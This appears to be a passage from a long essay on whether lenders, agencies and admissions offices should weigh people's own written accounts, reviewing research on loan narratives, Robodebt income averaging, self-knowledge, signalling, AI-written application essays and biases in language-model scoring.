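*Large language models predict cognition and education* (Wolfram, 2025) tested this with essays that British children born in a single week of 1958 wrote at age eleven on the theme "Imagine you are 25". Transcripts of 10,511 essays survive, most of them short. Wolfram used a language model to convert each essay into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and added several hundred measures of vocabulary, readability and errors. Wolfram then trained a combination of machine learning methods on this data to predict, among other things, the highest level of education each child had reached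 by age 33.

| Information used | R² for education at 33 |
|---|---|
| Parents' education | 0.12 |
| Broader family background | 0.18 to 0.19 |
| Genetic scores | 0.19 |
| Essay of about 250 words | 0.26 |
| Teachers' assessments | 0.29 |
| Essay, teachers and genes together | 0.38 |

The family background model was designed to use the same sort of data as the Fragile Families Challenge, and it reached a similar score. One short essay predicted outcomes better, and adding it to the teachers' assessments raised their score by 0.07. Wolfram takes these results as evidence against the claim that life outcomes are largely unpredictable, though a score of 0.38 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The two projects also predicted different outcomes in different countries and generations.

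It is unclear whether the essays worked because of what the children said about themselves. They predicted reading ability at eleven very well (R² = 0.59), but motivation at school hardly at all (R² = 0.08). Vocabulary diversity was one of the features the models selected most consistently. If a girl wrote that she would be a vet, the way she wrote may have been more informative than her ambition. Wolfram leaves the explanation to future research. If the essays mainly measured writing ability, they contained information that the family background data lacked, but the children did not intend to convey it.

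Real application essays can reveal things about applicants in the same way. Wolfram cites a study by Alvero and colleagues of 240,000 admission essays by 60,000 applicants to the University of California. The content and style of the essays accounted for up to 49 percent of the variation in applicants' scores on the SAT, an admissions test, and 16 percent of the variation in household income. A university that fed such essays into a model might therefore favor applicants from richer households, whatever they wrote about.

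### What borrowers' descriptions added

The evidence most similar to the nurse's letter comes from Prosper, an American lending platform where borrowers wrote descriptions in the hope of getting a loan. In 2019, Netzer and colleagues compared models that used the borrowers' text, their financial and demographic records, or both. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above a randomly chosen one who defaulted. An AUC of 50 percent is no better than tossing a coin.

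The record alone scored 70.7 percent, the text alone 66.7 and the two together 72.6. The unverified text came surprisingly close to the record, but much of its content must have overlapped with the record, because adding it raised the score by less than two points. The score rose most for borrowers with the worst credit grades, from 62.6 to 65.6, compared with 77.4 to 78.9 for those with the best. Netzer and colleagues suggest that text may be particularly useful when a lender has little financial information about someone. By a rough calculation, lenders who used the text to help choose the thousand most promising loans would have earned about $57,600 more on a million dollars.

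Some of the words suggest facts that a credit file would lack. Borrowers who repaid were more likely to use words related to graduating, a wedding or a promotion, which may point to a change in someone's circumstances that their credit history does not yet show. Mentions of payday loans (small, expensive short-term loans) helped predict default even when the model also included the borrower's credit grade. These examples are closer to what the nurse wants to tell the bank than a borrower's choice of pronouns is. But the model only counted words and pairs of words, and did not establish whether any particular borrower was about to graduate.

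Netzer and colleagues also compared the words associated with default to those associated with getting a loan. Overall, lenders seemed to respond to the text fairly sensibly, but phrases such as "explain why" were more strongly associated with lenders' decisions than with later default. People reading an account can evidently give its wording more weight than the outcomes justify.

*Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) found a smaller gain. It used Prosper loans from the same period, a more advanced language model, and a somewhat different borrower record that included length of employment and the number of recent credit inquiries. The best model had an AUC of 74.1 percent without text and 75.0 percent with it. Almost all of this gain disappeared when the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the descriptions and left the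 lending model unchanged.

Even the gain of 0.9 points may overstate what the original text contributed, because the model that used text was a different and more powerful type than the one that did not. When Cong and colleagues gave the text to more traditional models, the best reached only 74.5. But they estimated that using the text with their own model raised lenders' return on investment from 14.4 to 23.9 percent, so a small improvement in ranking borrowers can be worth a lot of money. That comparison is also between different types of model.

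The evidence varies across platforms. On two European lending platforms, researchers found that spelling errors, text length and certain emotional keywords had no meaningful connection to default. Prosper no longer uses borrowers' narratives.

All these studies share a problem that matters a great deal to the nurse. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Netzer and colleagues started with 122,479 loan requests but could check their predictions only for the one in six or so that were funded. Cong and colleagues used a statistical correction for this, which relies on assumptions about how the unmeasured influences on funding and repayment are related. Neither study could show what would have happened if lenders had believed the applicants they turned away, who are the people most likely to think that their record left something out.

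### Using patients' reports to improve a measurement

In the lending studies, researchers added people's words to the record. Researchers can also use patients' reports to show that the record measures the wrong thing. In 2021, a team of computer scientists, economists and public health researchers did this with knee pain.

Doctors usually judge the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays, using a scale called the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. It dates back decades and comes from research on white British patients. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients, even at the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, could be making their pain worse, or the grade could be failing to measure some of the damage in their knees.

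To distinguish between these explanations, the team trained a neural network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient had reported in that knee on a questionnaire. An ordinary system would have learned to imitate a radiologist's grade instead. The team trained the network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations from another 1,295.

In the test group, Black patients reported pain 10.6 points worse on the questionnaire's scale than other patients did. After the team adjusted for the standard grade, 9.7 points of the difference remained, so the grade accounted for only 9 percent of it. When they adjusted for the network's prediction instead, 6.1 points remained, so the prediction accounted for 43 percent. The prediction also accounted for more of the difference in pain between richer and poorer patients, and between those with more and less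 education, than the grade did.

The network's only input was the X-ray, so it must have used something in the image that was connected with pain but not captured by the standard grade. This is good evidence that the patients' reports contained information about their knees. Whose reports the network was trained on also mattered. When the team removed Black patients from the training data, the network still did better than the standard grade, but by much less.

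The finding could affect treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to have a knee replaced. In a simulation, the team used the network's measure to choose which knees to classify as severe, keeping the total number the same. The share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery rose from 11 to 22 percent. The team did not observe real surgical decisions and could not tell whether those patients would have benefited or which features of the knee the network was using.

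This way of using accounts avoids the problem of rare facts, since thousands of people answered the same questions about the same joint. But once trained, the network can score the next patient's X-ray without that patient's account. Its scores explained about 16 percent of the variation in reported pain, compared with 10 percent for the standard grade, so many people in severe pain must still have X-rays that it scores as fairly healthy. If a doctor treated the new score as an objective measure of pain, these patients might find it even harder to be believed.

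The participants were also research volunteers, and their answers did not affect whether they received a benefit or a place on a waiting list. Patients might answer differently if a hospital or an insurer used their answers to make such decisions.

### When the agency already has the account

In Australia, people on benefits had to report their income for each fortnight in which they received benefits, but the government treated a cruder record as grounds for doubting those detailed accounts. From 2015, the Department of Human Services ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry that began in 2022, found that the scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which did not produce accurate results as the department used it.

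The department compared what recipients had reported with the earnings their employers had declared for tax. According to passages from the commission's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the system prompted recipients to explain any difference online. If they did not reply, or did not give details that explained the difference, the department divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights, often over whatever period of employment the employer had given.

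Suppose a woman worked for 13 fortnights in a year and earned $2,000 in each, or $26,000 in total. She had no work in the other 13, correctly reported no income for them and received benefits. If her employer gave the whole year as her period of employment, the department would divide $26,000 by 26 and get $1,000 a fortnight. Her reports of no income would then look false.

Averaging also makes her income look too low in the fortnights when she worked, but the errors do not cancel out, because a benefit cannot fall below zero. In an invented example, the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above 100. When she had no work, she was entitled to the full 500. When she earned 2,000, she was entitled to nothing and claimed nothing. With an averaged income of 1,000, the benefit would be 50 dollars in every fortnight. The department would conclude that it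 had overpaid her by 450 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights without work, a debt of 5,850 dollars. Even if it credited her with 50 dollars for each of the other 13, she would seem to owe 5,200 dollars when she actually owed nothing.

Her situation was not unusual. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed government data for the commission and found that almost nobody in it had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he writes that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax and academic years do not coincide. He had warned about averaging in 2017.

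Warnings did not stop the scheme for some time, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that it continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. In November 2019, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records. The commission's final report, quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

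Robodebt is a stronger case for people's accounts than the others in one respect, because it involved real reports that affected real payments. It was also a much easier case, because the department only had to establish how much someone had earned in a past fortnight, not predict anything, and a payslip could usually settle that. The accounts were figures on an official form, without the vagueness of a letter about one's life. A bank that reads the nurse's letter has to decide what her career implies about the next few years, which no document can establish.

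The scheme also cannot show how honest recipients were in general. Some presumably did report too little, but a difference between a fortnightly report and a yearly average is almost no help in identifying them, because anyone with irregular work would show one. The department could have done better by adding up each person's reports and comparing the total with the employer's figure for the same period. If the woman in the example had reported all her earnings correctly, her total would have been 26,000 dollars, and the department would have had no reason to write to her.

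## How far can people's accounts of themselves be trusted?

Benefit recipients in the Robodebt scheme only had to report their past earnings, but the nurse's letter might contain several kinds of claims. She could write that she worked for eleven years without a break, that she moved to further her career, that she is careful with money and that she will repay the loan. The bank has reason to doubt these claims because she may be mistaken about herself or hiding the truth, or because a chatbot may have written the letter. It may also doubt an entirely true letter if she writes clumsily.

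### What people know about themselves

The nurse may not know why she changed jobs, even if she knows when. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people easily answer everyday questions such as "Why did you take that job?" but that their answers are often unreliable. They reviewed many psychological experiments and concluded that people explaining their own behaviour usually pick a plausible cause rather than observe the actual one. In one of their own studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason. In another study, people with insomnia blamed stress or anxiety and overlooked smaller causes, such as an overheated room or exercise just before bed.

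People can also misreport their own past opinions. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own views, believing they had a free choice. Their opinions shifted towards what they had written, but they reported that they had already held their new opinions a week earlier.

So if the nurse writes that she moved for better pay, she may be honest and still wrong. Perhaps she had fallen out with her manager and would have left for less pay. A bank that wants to know whether she will soon move again should not rely heavily on her explanation. But Nisbett and Wilson also grant that each person has "a great storehouse of private knowledge". This includes the facts of her own history, so their paper gives no reason to doubt the eleven years she reports. It also includes what she is feeling at the moment, and she usually knows her emotions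 and plans better than an observer does.

Some philosophers think that even the doubts about reasons go too far. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study because they expect introspection to reveal the causes of a decision process rather than the process itself. If so, the shoppers may have known how they went about choosing. This distinction is little help to the bank, which wants to know what caused the nurse to move.

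Loan officers have the same limits, so an officer who explains a refusal may name a plausible reason instead of the one that swayed her. Nisbett and Wilson expect more accurate reports from people who have learned explicit rules for their decisions, such as university admissions officials. An officer who refuses applicants on probation because the bank's rules require it can state her reason correctly, but she might not be able to if she went by a general impression of the letter.

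Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposes that people judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to see from outside, such as neuroticism, but worse on traits that are clearly good or bad to have, such as intelligence. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire recalls that people's views of their own intelligence and looks had almost no relationship to reality. Some rated themselves too high and others too low. Those close to them tended to be generous, but gave higher ratings to the people who were in fact more intelligent or better looking. A bank therefore could not correct for vanity by discounting every applicant's self-praise by the same amount.

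On Vazire's model, a husband or flatmate may be a better judge of how careful the nurse is with money than the nurse is, because most people would like to have this trait and those who live with someone see a good deal of it. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl found that laypeople strongly believe that people know themselves best. They tested this belief by comparing people's ratings of themselves, and other people's ratings of them, with their everyday behaviour. Vazire later concluded from this line of research that people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better.

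In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire explains that the "others" she compares people with are their friends and family. A loan officer has only a form, so even if the nurse knows herself no better than her sister does, she may still know far more about herself than the bank does.

A promise to repay combines a plan with a forecast. The nurse knows her plan better than anyone. Whether she will keep to it if the hospital cuts her hours depends partly on her character and partly on events nobody can foresee, like the death of Bella's father in the interviews by Lundberg and colleagues. The bank could give her forecast about as much weight as a well-informed friend's. She is nearly as reliable about her dates of employment as her old hospital is.

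### A motive to mislead

Someone who can describe themselves accurately may still lie. Economists who study this problem ask what the sender gives up by sending a message and whether the receiver can check it.

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it is free to send and nobody can check it. If the bank started lending to everyone who wrote "I am reliable", unreliable applicants would soon write it too, and the bank would learn nothing from it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative if both sides want roughly the same outcome. A patient who tells a doctor where it hurts usually wants the right treatment, so the doctor has reason to believe her. The nurse and the bank both want to avoid a loan that the nurse cannot repay, but an applicant who does not mind defaulting could write the same letter.

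A costly signal is more convincing because people who lack the quality in question would find it harder to send. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, education can be evidence of ability even if it teaches nothing, as long as able people find studying easier. A borrower could similarly offer a deposit that the bank keeps if she defaults. If she is confident of repaying, she expects to get it back, whereas someone who expects to default would expect to lose it. But a reliable borrower with no savings cannot make this offer.

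With verifiable disclosure, the applicant can withhold a fact but cannot easily fake it. For example, the nurse could provide a letter from the old hospital confirming the dates of employment.

Many people take advantage when nobody checks. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. From 2023, applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI, but the programme did not screen essays for it. In 2025, 56 percent of applicants sent at least one essay that a commercial detector classed, with high confidence, as mainly machine-written. The detector had flagged almost nobody in the three years before applicants had ChatGPT, so false alarms cannot explain the figure. More than half of the 2025 applicants therefore seem to have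 signed a false statement.

Some of them may have thought the ban did not cover using AI to polish their own drafts, but the detector also counts text that a tool has rewritten as AI writing. Misstating how one wrote an essay is also a smaller lie than inventing eleven years of employment. Even so, a bank could not safely assume that most applicants are truthful about things it will never check.

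But applicants have the same motive to mislead when they fill in the bank's own form. The bank can believe the nurse's "less than one year" because that answer doesn't help her, and it can believe a longer period because one phone call would expose a false answer. Checking the eleven years would take a second phone call. The motive to mislead is a reason for the bank to prefer claims it can check, whether they appear on the form or in a letter.

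### When silence counts against people

Once applicants can prove things about themselves, those who say nothing may come under suspicion. For example, a bank might have five equally large groups of applicants who have all just changed jobs, after working without a break for ten, eight, six, four and two years respectively. The bank does not ask how long they worked without a break, but it accepts certificates from former employers, which are free.

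If nobody sends a certificate, the bank treats everyone as average, with six years. Applicants with ten or eight years then gain by sending one. The bank infers that the rest have six years or fewer, and treats them as having the average of four. So the applicants with six years send certificates as well, which lowers the average among the rest to three, and those with four years follow. Only the applicants with two years are left, so the bank can tell how many years they have even though they send nothing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling.

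The argument assumes that everybody can get a certificate and that the bank knows this. Suppose instead that half of each group cannot get one, perhaps because the employer has closed or paid in cash. Among those who can, applicants with six years or more send their certificates and the others don't. The bank can no longer tell whether an applicant who sends nothing has a short career or couldn't get a certificate, and these applicants average just over five years. An applicant with ten years and no certificate is now worse off than before the bank accepted certificates, when it would have treated her as having six.

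Giving people the chance to describe themselves can also pressure them to do so. If the nurse had moved to get away from a violent husband, she might not want to tell the bank, but an empty box could look like an admission that she had no good reason. The bank could promise to ignore empty boxes, but an officer who has just read forty persuasive letters might find that hard, and a model trained on past applications could learn to use the blanks unless its designers prevented it. Asking every applicant for a few specific facts would reduce the pressure, but the bank would miss unusual ones.

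### Letters that a machine could have written

Readers could once learn something about a person from a careful letter, because writing one took time and skill. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured what such letters were worth on Freelancer.com, a website where workers bid for short jobs. They studied coding jobs, for which each worker submits a price and a written proposal. They used a language model to rate how closely each proposal addressed the advertised job, and click records to measure how long the worker had spent on the proposal.

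Before language models came into wide use, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by 26 dollars, in a sample where bids ran from 30 to 250 dollars. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it reflected effort, and workers who made more effort were more likely to complete the job. After the models came into wide use, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to have taken less effort.

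Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated what would happen if workers could not use proposals to show their ability. Employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Average wages fell by 5 percent. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they struggled to compete on price. Other information on the site, such as a worker's reputation, was a poor substitute because it explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ability. The simulation completely removes proposals as a signal of ability and holds everything else fixed, whereas a real website might introduce new ways for workers to show their skills.

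Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what employers on the same site did, using data on 5.8 million bids over eight months. On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a tool that writes a cover letter at one click. Employers could not see who had used it. After the launch, the correlation between how tailored a letter was and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 52 percent. The drop was larger among experienced employers, and it also affected letters written without the tool.

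Employers also began to rely more on the site's reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22 percent. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, a result they call preliminary. This is compatible with part of Galdin and Silbert's simulation, because employers can hire the same number of people but choose less able ones.

Both studies treat the letter as a sample of the worker's ability and effort, but the bank has no such interest in how well the nurse writes. Her account of her eleven years is just as true if a chatbot writes it, and the old hospital can confirm it either way. She loses only the advantage that a careful letter of her own might have given her. Similarly, Prosper borrowers' descriptions added almost nothing to the predictions once ChatGPT had rewritten them.

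Machine-written letters could still make facts harder to check, if only because there may be so many of them. Cui and colleagues cite a report that job applications on LinkedIn rose by 45 percent in a year, and many observers attribute much of the rise to AI. A chatbot can also supply plausible false details as easily as true ones. A bank that gives up on letters would have to rely on the record again, and would then refuse the nurse again. Employers on Freelancer.com made a similar change when they turned to reputation scores, which may favour established workers over newcomers because the scores come from past work on the site.

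Readers may also hold a letter against someone because they think a machine wrote it. Isley and colleagues estimated that each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, or by 2.6 points after adjusting for essay quality. In a separate experiment, admissions staff were better than chance at recognising AI-written essays, but an AI detector did not flag roughly a third of the essays they suspected. The staff also gave suspected essays lower marks, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for whether AI had written them, so some applicants probably lost marks for essays they had written themselves.

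This penalty may not be universal. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* analysed 815 applications to one school from 2023–24 and found no statistically significant link between estimated AI use and interviews or offers. But the estimate for interviews was too imprecise to rule out a substantial penalty.

A model that reads applications may have the opposite bias. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) used 2,245 human-written résumés to test whether language models favour résumés they wrote themselves, and reports that this bias can distort their evaluations of candidates. If a bank's model had the same bias, the nurse might improve her chances by guessing which chatbot the bank uses and writing her application with it.

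### Unequal skill at telling one's story

Applicants with equally good reasons may write letters of different quality. *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income* (Alvero, Giebel and colleagues, 2021) compared University of California application essays with applicants' family income and SAT scores. SAT scores, which critics have called a "wealth test", explained 12 percent of the variation in income, slightly less than essay style (13 percent) and clearly less than essay topics. Richer applicants wrote more about human nature and the search for answers, while poorer ones wrote more about tutoring and managing their time.

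The study did not cover admission decisions, so it does not show that anyone lost a place because of these differences. Not all of the differences concern skill. An applicant who describes doing her homework late at night after a shift is reporting a circumstance, and a fair reader might count it in her favour. But a university that drops the test and relies on essays won't get rid of the influence of income.

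*The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) examined 81,663 applications to a selective American university and found little sign that language models had helped poorer applicants, even though anyone can now use them to produce fluent prose. The study counted applicants with fee waivers, which require proof of financial need, as lower-income. In the 2023–24 cycle, language models produced an estimated 10 percent of the text in these applicants' essays, compared with 8 percent for the others.

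AI use was associated with lower odds of admission in both groups, but the difference was larger for applicants with fee waivers. At Lee and colleagues' threshold for high use, the odds for applicants with fee waivers were about 22 percent lower than those of non-users with the same grades, test scores and other credentials, compared with about 11 percent lower for other applicants. The method cannot reliably identify whether a particular applicant used AI, and Lee and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models caused the gap in admissions to widen. They suggest that readers may judge AI use differently depending on who the applicant is, and cite earlier research in which admissions readers distrusted polished essays that did not fit the rest of the file.

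Essays by language models could well cause that kind of distrust. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) trained classifiers on real applicants' essays and applied them to essays by several language models. The classifiers mostly attributed the models' essays to applicants who had college-educated parents and attended private schools, so a poorer applicant who uses a chatbot may sound like a richer one.

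People who write in a second language risk being falsely accused of using AI. In *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of essays by American schoolchildren to resemble that of non-native speakers, and the share that AI detectors flagged rose from about 5 to 57 percent. This is an imperfect test of false accusations, because ChatGPT had edited those essays. Isley and colleagues, who used a newer detector, found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often than others.

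A writer's first language can also affect the score a model gives their text. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested a model on 12,100 English exam essays by speakers of eleven languages. Trained raters had already sorted the essays into three bands. Within each band, the model scored speakers of European languages higher than speakers of East Asian ones. The bands are broad, so part of the gap may reflect real differences in English proficiency.

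That explanation fits another result less easily. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), GPT-4o made larger errors scoring non-native speakers when it correctly identified them as non-native. Models may also penalise people for being informal. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models on essays and on answers in mathematics and programming, and found that they marked down informal language more than any other feature of style tested, even when instructed not to.

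These experiments used examination essays and schoolwork, not letters to a bank. Grammar errors are a good reason to deduct marks in an English examination. But if a bank judged the nurse's letter on its grammar, she could lose her loan for a mistake that has nothing to do with repayment.

However, models do not always disadvantage poorer people. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) gave four language models 30,000 invented college applications that contained facts about each applicant's background but no essays. The models consistently favoured applicants from poorer families, even when academic performance was the same. A model given evidence that an applicant is poor may therefore compensate for it, but the study does not show how it would respond to a poorly written essay.

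Much may depend on what the model has to look for. In *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023) trained models to find evidence of seven qualities, such as leadership and perseverance, in 150-word essays about applicants' activities. The models learned from people's separate judgements of each quality. When the researchers applied them to more than 300,000 further essays, the average gap in scores between demographic groups was about 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 for standardised test scores. The models' scores modestly predicted who would graduate from college within six years.

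Alvero and colleagues measured what an essay as a whole reveals about the writer's background, whereas Lira and colleagues looked for particular kinds of evidence, which depended much less on background. A bank could follow the second approach by having someone list the employers, dates and reasons in each letter, then judging only the list. It could also let applicants send just a list, or tell their story to an officer over the phone.

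None of this would help an applicant who leaves out the decisive fact because she does not know it matters. Someone whose parents have dealt with banks may know to mention eleven years of unbroken work, while another applicant might mention it only if the loan officer asked.

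## Is a person owed an answer even when it would not improve accuracy?

Letters can be mistaken, dishonest or badly written, so reading them might not improve a bank's decisions. Suppose a bank runs a year-long trial in which loan officers read a letter from every applicant the model refuses, and may reverse the refusal. The officers approve some good borrowers, including the nurse, but they also approve some bad ones who fool them, and the bank's share of wrong decisions stays the same. If the only point of an account is to make decisions more accurate, nobody has grounds to object when the bank wants to stop reading the letters.

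Several philosophers think people would still have a complaint, but their arguments support different duties. A duty to listen requires the bank to consider what the nurse wrote before it decides her case. A duty to answer also requires the bank to tell her how it treated each relevant claim and why. Administrative law also separates the two. Mashaw (2007) lists the right to be heard separately from the rights to receive a response to a petition and to obtain reasons.

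### Being heard as someone who knows things

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig distinguishes informants, who tell us things, from sources of information, from which we work things out. A visitor who says it is raining is an informant, while one who silently drips on the carpet is a source. Miranda Fricker uses this distinction in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), where she defines testimonial injustice as giving a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about the kind of person she is. One of her main examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. White jurors refuse to believe Tom Robinson, a black man, and in Fricker's view this denies him the standing of an informant.

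Applied to automated decisions, the argument would run:

1. It wrongs a person to use her only as a source of information when she is trying to tell you something she knows.
2. A system that decides from the record alone, or merely counts the words in her letter, uses her only as a source.
3. So the system wrongs her, even if its decision is accurate.

A bank that ignores every applicant's account does not commit testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, because it does not believe some applicants less than others out of prejudice. Using people as sources is also often harmless. A doctor who measures a patient's cholesterol instead of asking him has not insulted him, because he doesn't know it. The argument is more convincing for the nurse, who knows her employment history and has offered it.

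Prejudice can still affect whose word a system accepts. If the officials behind Robodebt trusted averages more than people's own reports because they expected people on benefits to cheat, that would fit Fricker's definition closely. In 2023, Giorgia Pozzi applied the idea to software that scores American patients' risk of misusing opioids. A doctor who trusts the score over a patient's description of her pain may wrong her as someone who knows about her own pain, as well as treating her badly.

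Fricker also describes hermeneutical injustice, in which people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because society lacks the concepts for it. Her best-known example is sexual harassment before the term existed. The German care form has a somewhat similar fault because it uses a single rating for conditions that come and go, although applicants may have the words to describe their bad weeks. Letting applicants help design the form would do more to fix this than replying to each of them.

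Fricker's argument supports a duty to listen. An officer who reads the nurse's letter with an open mind, checks the dates and still refuses the loan has treated her as an informant, even if he never writes back. A reply would assure the nurse that somebody had read her letter, but not knowing whether anyone listened is a different complaint from Fricker's.

### What people have the last word on

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran argues that we normally take people's word for what they believe and intend because they make up their own minds, not because they observe themselves especially well. Someone asked whether she intends to stay in her job usually thinks about the job rather than about evidence of her intentions, and decides as she answers. Talia Bettcher, writing about trans people in 2009, gave an ethical reason for taking people's word about themselves. She argued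 that even if a person can be mistaken about herself, other people are not entitled to announce on her behalf who she is.

A loan decision mostly concerns neither a person's identity nor their commitments, so it mostly doesn't overrule them on either. Even if people have the last word on both, that doesn't show that decision-makers must defer to their accounts. The nurse can commit herself to repaying, but she can't decide that the hospital will keep her on, and neither Moran nor Bettcher gives her special authority over that.

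Moran borrows from Jean-Paul Sartre the example of a gambler who has resolved to stop gambling. If the gambler treats his resolution as just a fact about his psychology and wonders how long it will last, he is no longer really resolved. The nurse should not think about her promise to repay in that way, but the bank may, because the promise isn't its own and it stands to lose the money. The bank would overstep only if it told her that she did not really intend to repay.

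When a decision depends on a person's identity, giving them an answer is not enough. If a benefits office infers a claimant's gender from other data and she says the entry is wrong, she expects the office to change it. Even a careful explanation of why it preferred its own inference would make things worse. An applicant for care likewise has the final say on which activities matter most to her, but not on how many hours of help they require.

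### Speaking up for oneself

The nurse has an interest in the decision whether or not she has any special insight into herself. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to further them within an institution. This includes having some say in the rules, planning around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of these because he never learns what he is charged with. Vredenburgh's argument is roughly:

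1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy in hierarchical institutions that they cannot easily avoid.
2. They can't advocate for themselves unless the institution explains its rules and the reasons for them.
3. Institutions can provide these explanations at a tolerable cost.
4. So people have a right to them.

Evidence of unfairness may not be enough for a rejected applicant, who can hardly tell whether using a test is objectionable without knowing why the employer thinks it is relevant. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for several low-skill service jobs. He was rejected each time after a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint, but Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position would not have complained.

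Vredenburgh defends a much narrower right than a right to an answer. She thinks tailoring explanations to each person would cost too much, and proposes general descriptions of the rules, along with experts and advocates who would help people use them free of charge. The bank could explain its rule to the nurse before she wrote anything, by printing on its application form that it counts time in the current job because borrowers with short tenure have defaulted more often.

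General explanations can help people correct mistakes. Vredenburgh argues that once campaigners had publicised how Robodebt calculated debts, people could do this without learning the details of their own case. But they could prove those mistakes with a payslip. The nurse could understand the bank's rule perfectly, write to say that it misjudges her, and still get no answer.

Vredenburgh's argument supports a duty to answer only if we add that a person is not really representing her interests to an institution that can ignore whatever she tells it. This seems right, and Vredenburgh comes close to it when she says that an explanation of why someone lost a benefit cannot overturn the decision without an appeals process. She also describes how, after Indiana automated welfare decisions, applicants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to call, so they couldn't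 find out which document or signature was missing.

A person's claim to an answer depends on how hard the institution is to avoid, whether or not answers improve accuracy overall. Vredenburgh's argument covers private institutions that distribute goods people can hardly do without. She thinks credit matters more in societies with very unequal incomes, and that tailored explanations matter less if lenders use several different scoring models. The nurse therefore has a weaker claim to an answer if another bank would lend to her.

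### Can institutions explain themselves?

Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can provide the explanations people want. A useful explanation usually identifies a factor without which the decision would have gone the other way, and it is unclear whether anyone can reliably find such factors in complex models. This problem is serious for explaining a score but less serious for answering a letter, because an officer who cites the rule about probation needs to know the bank's policy, not how its model works.

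People often also want to know why a factor mattered. In one of Taylor's examples, a lender rejects a mortgage application because the applicant lacks a long loan history. The lender might value that history as a sign of responsible borrowing, or only because it correlates with wealth, which would be less fair. But a model has no reasons of its own, and Taylor compares asking it for them to asking a cloud why it rained on you. The company may have reasons, but it often keeps them secret.

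This objection is a good reason to require answers from the bank rather than its software. Its managers chose to use the model and disregard letters, and they can defend those choices. Gillis and Simons, in *Explanation < Justification*, similarly argue that the form of an explanation should depend on who is justifying what to whom.

Taylor also worries that a right to explanation would burden companies with far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced. She recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to act on, whatever the reasons behind its decisions. She compares this to Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think.

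Judging outcomes works well for patterns that affect many people. But in the bank's trial, overall outcomes were equally good with and without letters, so a review of accuracy would find nothing to correct. The nurse's case would count as one of the errors that any system makes. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect individual autonomy. Huang and Grote object that proposals like hers leave out individuals' agency, but they do not say how much an institution should have to spend to preserve it.

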